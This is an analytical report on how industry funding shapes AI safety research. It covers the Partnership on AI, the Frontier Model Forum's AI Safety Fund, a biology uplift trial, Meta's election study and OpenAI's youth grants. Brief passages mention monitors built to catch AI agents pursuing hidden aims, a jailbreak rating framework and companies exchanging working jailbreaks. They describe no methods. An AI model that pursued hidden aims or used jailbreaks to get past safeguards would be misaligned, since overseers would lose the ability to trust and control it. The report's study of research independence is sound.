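In the model, even small amounts of company funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts made the problem worse. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to select and its money did no damage. Some communities with varied methods settled on the wrong treatment without any company money, so funding does not explain all the errors.

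Most surprisingly, the research community in Holman and Bruner's model became less accurate when they added a public funder that supported the most productive researchers. This happened because company money had already raised the output of researchers whose methods favoured the company, and the public funder then rewarded them again. Public money helped when the funder ignored any output that the company had paid for. In AI safety, therefore, a philanthropic budget much larger than the companies' cash gifts would not automatically cancel out the companies' selection of researchers. Much depends on whether the philanthropist picks people by their past output.

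The model needs several assumptions to produce these results:

- Researchers use different methods, and the company can tell which ones favour its product.
- The company funds only researchers with those methods.
- Productive researchers train more of the next generation.
- Researchers take their colleagues' results at face value and do not correct for differences in method.

The modellers also assumed that the company's product was the worse option, so their simulations show what selection can do when a company backs the wrong method, but not how often that happens.

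Some parts of AI safety fit these assumptions better than others. Researchers disagree about how to test models, and publications matter in academic careers. But OpenAI would find it hard to fund only favourable methods through the Alignment Project, because a government institute runs the selection. A company has more control when it awards grants itself or decides who can use its data.

Meta's study of the 2020 US election with outside academics is an example of a company selecting researchers and experiments by controlling access. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the two academic leaders already had ties to Meta, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project. Meta also had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

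### Caution about the next grant

Researchers who need a grant renewed have a reason to avoid displeasing the funder, even if the funder never threatens them. They can see which colleagues keep their funding and guess what the funder likes. Some may then drop an awkward question before they write a proposal.

After taking industry money, Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect of the heart drugs and began to study them much more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts, the kind of thing colleagues notice. Abdalla and Abdalla give a cruder example. Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after its students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

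Their AI example is weaker. The Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre, gets about a third of its money from industry. They say it has largely stayed quiet about ethical problems that its funders cause, but admit that the funding may not be the reason. Its staff may be interested in other things, and an idea that a researcher abandons early leaves no record.

Company control over access can also narrow what is studied. X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete all the data they had collected through its programming interface or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They argue that researchers who fear losing such access may be less willing to publish work based on data they collected in other ways. A safety researcher who needs early access to an unreleased model could have similar worries.

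Unrestricted gifts reduce this caution but do not remove it, because the recipient still hopes for the next gift.

### Credibility by association and the tobacco comparison

A company that funds respected scientists or charities can benefit from their reputation. It can point to them as evidence of its good intentions, whatever they find and whether or not it changes its products.

Tobacco companies did this for decades. In 1954, soon after a widely read magazine article linked smoking to lung cancer, they placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 the Council had awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

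Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of the Council's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over the harm cigarettes cause, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had accepted the Council's grants.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' grants, like tobacco money, can improve a company's image, give it influence over universities and researchers' questions, and help it find sympathetic academics. They cite the Partnership on AI as an example of image-building and quote a complaint that no nonprofit member "has any power in this partnership". The complaint seems too strong, since the partnership's bylaws give nonprofits half the board seats, although those seats do not let nonprofits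 change how the member companies behave.

Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the comparison has limits. Litigation forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their motives, but no similar collection exists for AI companies, so they do not claim to prove intent. They also say they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a negative gut reaction, which is a good reason to judge each mechanism on its own evidence.

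Another difference from the tobacco case is that the AI Safety Fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures a danger of its company donors' own products. The tobacco lawyers would have refused an equivalent proposal. A closer match would be a subject that company-backed bodies don't study, and market power may be one. As of October 2020, the Partnership had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). It had, however, started an initiative on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely.

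Casper and colleagues draw a different lesson from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies used calls for more research to argue for delaying regulation. A funder could therefore gain from new studies without controlling their results, because it can cite any open question as a reason to wait. Some calls for more evidence are sincere, and Casper and colleagues want governments to make rules that would produce more of it.

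### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, made the best-known protest by a member of the Partnership on AI when it resigned in October 2020 after about a year. In its letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies.

Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and it concluded that the Partnership's publications could not match that position. The Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, which had led or supported bans on it. The Partnership had published an educational resource on the technology without taking a position on its use.

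Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. Lyons said members had already made some incremental changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Lyons also said the Partnership had influenced companies on fairness and transparency but declined to name them, so outsiders could not check the claim. On facial recognition, the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

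The resignation is good evidence that one member thought the Partnership had failed to influence companies, but weaker evidence that company money decided the Partnership's position. A body that needs agreement between sellers of a technology and people who want to ban it would struggle to support a ban even if a government paid all its costs. The Partnership had also opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, so it could take a firm position on some uses of AI. The American Civil Liberties Union still appeared among its partners in 2025.

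### Evidence from interviews and news reports

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society. They asked about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Experts in 10 interviews named academic capture, meaning that companies influence academics who may then influence policymakers. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13.

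One interviewee described companies supporting people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs", a practice close to industrial selection. Another said that academics' dependence on companies' computing power favours research that is useful to those companies.

These interviews are evidence that informed people see a problem and can explain how it might work, but they do not measure how common it is. The sample was not random and left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer also showed people a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most, so some may have named academic capture because they saw it there. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a later interview study of AI safety and ethics experts, found similar concern about commercial influence,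 along with respect for companies' data and research talent.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 capture mechanisms in five categories. One of the mechanisms is paying for outside research and education. The researchers drew up the list from earlier research and weekly expert discussions, then tested and refined it on 100 news articles, in which they counted 249 instances of the mechanisms.

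The counts depended heavily on which articles the team read. Researchers had collected 25 of them in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of major AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The counts also depended heavily on judgement. Two people labelled each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

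Counts of news stories are especially likely to miss influence over research, because few university grants make the news and abandoned proposals almost never do. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

### Replies to the critics

Public funders also choose topics, as DARPA did for AI Forge. In a comment on the Princeton CITP post, Glyn Adgie asked whether research funding controlled by politicians would be any better than corporate sponsorship. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that the US National Science Foundation relies mainly on peer review and is fairly well protected from politics.

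Critics can add that a science agency does not sell the product under study. But every funder neglects some topics, and the damage is greatest when all funders neglect the same ones. This can happen without company pressure. The largest philanthropic funders of AI safety concentrate on catastrophic risks, as the Frontier Model Forum does, so a researcher who studies everyday harms may gain little by seeking funding from one instead of the other.

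Dietterich also argued that shared interests can look like influence. Academics, companies and governments all want AI systems that are more reliable, secure and easier to understand, and he saw no question of "control" where they agree. He suggested that academics might even be setting the corporate research agenda, because companies have hired so many professors. He was more concerned about research on who gains or loses power from AI, where he wrote that academics must act as a counterweight to companies, and that governments and foundations should provide steady funding.

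Agreement between a company and its grantees cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect it. In Holman and Bruner's account, the funded researchers sincerely held their views before they received any money. If interests are shared, researchers would have studied much the same questions without company money, though perhaps more slowly, whereas if selection is at work, the mix of questions and methods would have been different. Testing this requires a comparison with research that companies did not fund, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) notes that earlier work had not compared company-funded papers with publicly funded and unfunded ones.

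## The case for accepting company money under conditions

A middle view holds that researchers can accept company money if its terms keep the company from controlling the work. *New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* makes an early version of this case for data held by internet companies, arguing that sharing will succeed only if it protects users' privacy, the company's trade secrets and the independence of the science.

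On this view, the funder's name matters less than what the agreement lets the funder do. The table sets out six common safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | A company paying for one project and steering it | The company may not renew the gift, and may hold a board seat |
| Outside administrator | Donors choosing who gets grants | Donors still set the fund's purpose, and the administrator can change |
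| Contractual right to publish | A funder's veto over findings | Researchers may choose not to publish, or may lack the data they need |
| Pre-registration | Changing the question or analysis to suit the results | A poor design, or work the company did in private beforehand |
| Disclosure | Hidden funding | Any influence the money had, and incomplete declarations |
| Refusing company money | Fear of losing the company's next grant | Dependence on the company's data and models |

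### Unrestricted gifts and disclosure

The Partnership on AI combines the first and fifth of these safeguards when it explains how it paid for one study. Its *Funding Disclosure* states that the Partnership covered all the costs itself, including two online meetings. It names Apple as a donor and founding partner, and adds that an Apple employee sat on the Partnership's board when the study first came out. Ordinary acknowledgements rarely mention a funder's board seat. But the notice doesn't give the size of Apple's gift. Its rule that funding be unrestricted also covers only "primary corporate funding", so a company could still pay for a particular project separately.

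Disclosure depends on researchers reporting their own ties, and many do not. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken money from them, or collaborated with their employees. It counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period, three to five years depending on the journal.

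The study found industry ties in 49% of the articles, but a reader could identify a link to industry from the text of only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with a tie. Editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of those articles mentioned the editor's ties.

The definition of a tie was broad enough to count someone who had worked with a Google employee on one project, even if the article was about Facebook. That person might honestly have thought the link irrelevant. But the search also missed a lot of funding. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors had company funding.

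In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals prompt authors more than once, audit past papers, share a database of conflicts and penalise people who fail to disclose them. With better records, readers would know who paid for a study. The study itself would be the same, though, and readers would still have to judge how much to discount it because of its funding.

### How the AI Safety Fund changed hands

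The AI Safety Fund began with an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the fund as "administered independently" by the institute and says research outcomes will be posted on a public website. From the start, the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of frontier models. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, with open calls to follow.

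That independence ended in 2025, when Meridian began winding down and the company-controlled Forum took over. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund chose its next 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals. Meridian was still in charge when the calls for those proposals went out in late 2024. The announcement mentions a rigorous review but doesn't identify the reviewers. It also says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems, which gives the Forum more say over topics than a broad open call would.

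There is no sign that the Forum used the change to avoid awkward research. The 11 recipients include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that pursue hidden aims, and FAR.AI, which has exposed a fault in Google's Gemini model. Meridian's closure is also enough to explain the change. But donors who want lasting separation need a plan for replacing the administrator, and the Forum didn't mention one in either of its announcements.

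The Alignment Project has two organisations between OpenAI and the researchers. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), while the UK government's AI Security Institute runs the selection. If Renaissance Philanthropy closed, OpenAI would not automatically gain control over the choice of projects.

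### A trial of AI help with laboratory biology

The Forum also helped pay for a large experiment on whether AI models make it easier for beginners to do laboratory work that could be used for bioweapons. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but a high score on written questions does not show that a beginner with the same model could do the work by hand. The 94% figure comes from METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a personal account by one of the trial's senior authors. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.

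*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decided who got help from an LLM. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio (a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics) and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

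The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Seventy-seven could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, on study computers that blocked AI tools. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The core tasks were cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters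 that can block dangerous questions. Two couriers collected and shuffled the finished samples so that the staff assessing them did not know which group had produced each one.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a trial like this would give a result at least as favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

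Nine successes are too few to settle the question. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, where the odds are successes divided by failures. In the internet group the odds were:

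5 ÷ 71 ≈ 0.07

Doubling the odds gives 0.14, or a completion rate of about 12%. So even if AI had nearly doubled the share of beginners who could finish the core tasks, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

There were also signs of a modest benefit, with the AI group succeeding more often on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell growth, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

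Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Their caution matters more now because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

Pre-registration makes the trial easier to trust. The team publicly registered the design before participants started, and registered a detailed analysis plan before it knew who was in which group. It replaced the planned statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are rare. After the sessions ended, it also cut by four fifths the amount of virus that counted as success, because participants had received too little DNA to make the original amount. The researchers made both changes before they could compare the groups, so they had no obvious way to favour one of them.

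### Who could stop the trial's publication

Before the results came out, the Frontier Model Forum promised in its post *Latest from the FMF* that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review all the findings to determine whether and when they would be released.

Hong and colleagues describe a board that was closer to the funders. It advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and "authorized publication". The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. The paper thanks ten board members by name, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director.

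Funders therefore held two of the ten seats on a board that could have blocked publication of the results. The paper does not explain how the board made decisions. The funders could not have won a majority vote by themselves, but if the board required unanimous agreement, either of them could have prevented publication. The board as a whole is poorly described as "independent", though the word fits most of its members.

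The funders also advised on parts of the trial's design, though they had no authority over it. Staff from all six of the Forum's member companies helped design or run the trial. Some of this help was probably hard to avoid, since the researchers needed models without the usual filters. But it gave the companies an early view of a study about their own products.

The paper declares no competing interests, though it names the funders and describes their board seats elsewhere. A reader who checked only the declaration would miss the connection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several technology papers that acknowledged industry funding but declared no competing interests, which they consider a clear conflict with many journals' rules.

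The team posted its analysis code, including the code for analyses it added later. Outsiders can use the code to check how the researchers calculated their results and to look for questionable choices. They cannot learn from it what the board discussed or what would have happened if the results had been different.

### What a published null result shows about independence

Publishing a null result, one that finds no clear effect, may reveal little about a board's honesty. If one board publishes everything and another publishes every result that suits the companies but only half of those that don't, both will publish a null result that suits the companies. Its publication therefore doesn't help an outsider tell which board was in charge. Publication of an unwelcome result doubles the odds that it was the honest board.

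The trial's main result mostly suited the companies. It suggested that their models had not made beginners much more dangerous, which weakens the case for restricting the models. It did not suit them entirely, because some of them had publicly described biological misuse as a serious risk. Still, its publication is only weak evidence that the board would have approved a result that showed a large effect.

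The researchers' write-up is better evidence. They reported the signs of benefit in the paper's abstract, along with the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for a wider audience, also describes a positive trend. The funders evidently did not insist on a purely reassuring account. There is also no reason to think they wanted a trial too weak to find anything, since the original plan aimed for a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect.

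A large positive effect would have been a much harder test, because it could have embarrassed the companies and would also have given the board its best security reason to delay publication. If nothing had been published, outsiders could not have known whether the reason was embarrassment or security. A promise to release at least the main completion rates by a fixed date would have reduced this problem, since nobody could learn how to make a virus from two percentages.

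### Meta's 2020 election partnership

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by refusing company money, but they may still need the company's data. The academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta needed its data but took no money from the company, although Meta paid for the study. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the group and selected 15 colleagues. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

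Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He sat in on about 350 online meetings and carried out 41 interviews. Wagner, who named the arrangement "independence by permission", called the work trustworthy in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, but did not consider the partnership a model for others.

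The academics controlled part of the work. They made the final decisions about research design, interpretation and the wording of the papers. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. When Meta wanted to release a statement about the findings before the papers came out, the academics objected and Meta waited.

Meta controlled the data and what the academics could test. It could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test on users. They would have had to become temporary Meta employees to get the raw data, so they checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen instead. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said it could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether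 Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they thought least likely to show large effects. They also had good scientific reasons, since experiments were quicker to analyse and gave better evidence of causes. But the first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not caused much polarization, when at least 13 more papers were still to come. Wagner thought that a statement by Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, went further than the papers justified.

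Pre-registration did not solve the problems with this project. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that one study disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. They also report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study without telling the public. The measures reduced how much of this content users saw, but the papers did not mention them, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution.

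In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish it whatever the results. This protects unwelcome results once the journal has accepted the plan, but a company that already holds the data can analyze it before deciding whether to propose the study.

A registered plan can also set a strict or lenient test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta used a lenient threshold in an earlier study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. The election project used stricter corrections because it tested many outcomes at once. In one experiment, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump. The P value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice. The objection is to applying a higher standard when looking for harm than for benefits.

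In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the academics on the project, strongly dispute the claim that they let Meta control how the project coded its variables. But they agree that companies should not have so much power over data access. Their position is close to Wagner's view that the academics worked honestly within limits that Meta set.

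This kind of independence is also expensive. The academics could afford research assistants and their own public relations firm, but Wagner noted that researchers in many other countries could not do the work without company money. A general ban on company funding could therefore leave such research to rich universities.

Meta's permission also did not last. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, no similar partnership covered the 2024 election, and Meta made its platforms harder for academics to study.

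Wagner proposed conditions for independent research. Researchers should not depend entirely on the company for money. They should have the raw data, be able to learn from people inside the company how the platform works, and help decide which work comes first. The biology trial accepted industry funding, but it came closer than Meta's project to meeting the conditions on money and data, because two other organisations shared the cost and the researchers collected their own data in a laboratory.

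### OpenAI's terms for research on children and teenagers

Two OpenAI programmes from autumn 2026 show how much publication terms can differ, even at one company. In November, OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The network belongs to a coalition of governments, UN agencies, technology companies, civil society groups and others that began work in July (Global Issues, *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and their findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive.

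These terms come from a charter that OpenAI signed at the Paris Peace Forum, so they do not depend only on a company's blog post. The French presidency also published the charter, *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), which has a section on independent research and annexes on organising the programme and communicating results.

The other programme, which OpenAI announced in September, has weaker terms but more money. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. A panel of OpenAI's experts and advisers chooses the projects. They consider how well a proposal complements the company's internal research agenda and whether it can produce trustworthy findings, favourable or not. They may prefer work that involves ChatGPT.

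Every team in the September programme must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. OpenAI "strongly" encourages teams to publish but does not require it. A researcher with an unwelcome result who hoped for another grant could send the report to OpenAI and not publish it. The company would then know something about its product that parents and regulators did not. The November promise to publish all findings should prevent this, but a right to publish would not, because the researcher would be choosing not to use it.

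Grantees may have to sign an agreement with OpenAI. The public call does not set out the agreement's terms, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company could ask for changes to a paper or delay its publication.

OpenAI's November pledge will support shared tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. Whoever designs those tools will influence many later studies, much as the choice of a quick measure influenced research on heart drugs. The announcement does not identify the designers or give a deadline for publishing results.

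Access to data may be a bigger obstacle than the publication terms. In *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) attacked an earlier OpenAI programme of up to $2 million for research on safety and well-being. They argued that such grants pay for studies that cannot succeed, because companies withhold the information and resources researchers need. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 announcements offers researchers records of how young people use ChatGPT.

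A team can survey teenagers, follow them over time or watch how they use a chatbot without company records, just as Active Site collected its own data. So "cannot succeed" seems too strong a claim about all of this work. But rare harms are difficult to find in a study of a few hundred volunteers. To learn how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to a teenager in crisis, a researcher would probably need OpenAI's records, and a contract that protects the right to publish would not give the researcher access to them.

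## What the bodies publish and what they hold back

A right to publish matters only if people use it. The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI have both existed long enough for outsiders to compare what the two organizations release with what they say they keep private.

### The Frontier Model Forum's publications

In September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 30 documents, not counting news posts. In November the Forum added a system for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), bringing the total to at least 31 since the Forum began in July 2023.

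| Type | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 18 | Definitions, current practices and options, from red teaming to security for AI agents |
| Technical reports | 5 | How companies can carry out their safety frameworks |
| Public comments | 5 | Replies to US government consultations |
| Research update | 1 | AI and nuclear security |
| Testimony | 1 | A House hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026 |
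| Rating framework | 1 | Jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack abilities |

The Forum's publishing has not slowed. It issued seven briefs in 2024, four briefs and four of the technical reports in 2025, and six briefs in the first seven months of 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's briefs usually start with a discussion. For biology, the Forum holds regular meetings of specialists from inside and outside its member companies, and these contributed to three of the briefs. The Forum says one of these briefs aimed to "document and build a preliminary consensus". According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, subject experts also review biology papers before release, because a paper about AI and biological threats can itself be a hazard. The page does not name the reviewers.

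The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is a brief on how much companies should disclose about biological safety tests. It lists no authors and contains no data. The footnotes mention some dissent, but without names or numbers. Many experts wanted companies to disclose publicly how they enhance a model before testing it, for example by giving it extra training or tools. The Forum left this out of its public category because there was "not sufficient consensus".

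When publication requires consensus, a few objectors could keep information private even if most of the experts wanted it released. It would help to know whether the objectors worked for the companies, but readers cannot tell from the brief.

The technical reports have a similar purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes current approaches and treats the acceptable balance of risk and benefit as a matter for wide public discussion. Such papers are useful to a company writing a safety policy, or to an official who wants to know what the large developers do. They are less useful for checking whether the practices work, because that requires measurements. Most of the measurements connected with the Forum come from researchers it has helped to fund, who publish under their own names.

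The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use the jailbreak, and how easily they could discover it. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) likened the system to CVSS, the usual scale for rating software flaws. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If it publishes the results, outsiders will have some data on how reliable the ratings are.

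### The Partnership on AI's publications

The Partnership on AI's output is harder to count because its *Annual Report 2025* gives no total. It mentions three reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and groups the rest of the year's work by theme, including the effects of AI on workers and trust in information.

Members write some of the material themselves. Organisations that support the Partnership's 2023 guidelines on AI-generated media contribute case studies of how they applied them. OpenAI, for example, wrote about labelling images from its DALL·E model. These case studies can give outsiders details that only the company has. But each company chooses which case to describe, so the case studies don't reliably show how often members follow the guidelines.

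In 2025 the Partnership on AI set up the SAIGE Council, a permanent group of researchers and other experts, to advise on the independence and rigour of its work. An outside check would be useful because the Partnership's board chair that year, Jerremy Holland, was also Apple's director of AI research. The Partnership does not explain in its annual report whether the council reviews individual publications or what happens if it objects to one.

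### Three tiers for biological safety tests

The Forum's 2025 brief sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the type of test, a model's overall accuracy, and a sample question with the name of the virus removed |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and some contractors | A full scenario of how an attacker might use a model, detailed test methods |
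| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | A specific way to make a model give dangerous answers, training data, private test questions |

Information is shared more widely only when there is "high confidence" that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity gives someone a dangerous idea, even without instructions for carrying it out. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to publish, so information is withheld when its safety is in doubt.

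The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists 18 kinds of information, and for eight of them the decision to publish depends on the test results. For example, the names of the models tested are normally public, but the Forum recommends withholding a name if the test revealed a flaw that could greatly increase biological risks. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level.

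This could bias the public record towards reassuring results. Suppose two companies test whether their models give dangerous help. One model performs poorly, so its company publishes the model's name, the methods and the score. The other model gives dangerous help, and its company publishes only "high risk". Both companies have followed the guidelines, but the detailed public results will mostly cover models that looked safe.

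Even a reader who knows the rule can't easily tell whether a missing detail is a warning, because the guidelines also let companies withhold information for commercial reasons. The Frontier Model Forum puts detailed methods in the trusted tier if they are too sensitive "or proprietary", and lists proprietary concerns alongside misuse as a reason to keep training data private.

Some of the experts the Forum consulted made a good argument for disclosing more when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the test details are less likely to help an attacker, and if it is false, outsiders need those details to find the mistake.

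According to the brief, a company could share a specific vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The Forum proposes no similar time limit for private datasets or detailed methods. It also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance, within trusted networks or fully private. The laboratory trial with beginners that the Forum helped fund was considerably more open, since the team released its analysis code.

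### What the companies share only with each other

The 2025 agreement among Frontier Model Forum members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats is voluntary. Companies may use the information they receive for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving defences or designing tests. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, explains that the legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Competitors would probably share very little without these protections.

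By February 2026 the companies had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum later reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but did not describe them. It also did not say how many flaws the companies had shared or fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is.

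The May brief describes sharing only among the six members. The Forum hoped to include other frontier developers and was exploring ways to share information with governments. Its mandate also mentions civil society, but the brief has no specific plan for giving nonprofit groups or university researchers access to the exchange.

Governments learn some of this information in other ways. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that many developers already had voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) also asks for clear guidance on when sensitive information companies give agencies might become public. Firm promises of confidentiality would probably encourage companies to tell the government more, but they would also reduce the chance that anyone else found out.

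A collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker, which is a strong reason to keep the contents of the exchange private. The case for withholding basic statistics is weak, because publishing the number of serious flaws reported in a year and the share that companies fixed within three months would help outsiders judge whether the agreement works without showing anyone how to break into a model.

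The exchange has also produced research materials that outsiders can't see. The Frontier Model Forum used it to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions that could have harmless or harmful purposes. In February it hoped to share more about these later in 2026, but its September publication list included no datasets. The Forum also plans to create tools for the wider safety field that are too sensitive for public release. A count of its public documents therefore misses some of its work, possibly including the parts other safety researchers would find most useful.

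### Access to two biology benchmarks

The Forum's annual report describes finished work by two recipients of AI Safety Fund grants, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. Both grants appear to come from the first round, since the fund did not award second-round grants until November 2025. Both projects led to papers, so at least two of the 12 first-round grants produced research that the public can find.

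That is a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report does not link the other ten grants to any papers, and the Forum's publication list leaves out grantees' work. Anyone who wants to know what the first $4 million paid for has to trace the recipients one at a time. A page linking each grant to its results would solve this and cost very little.

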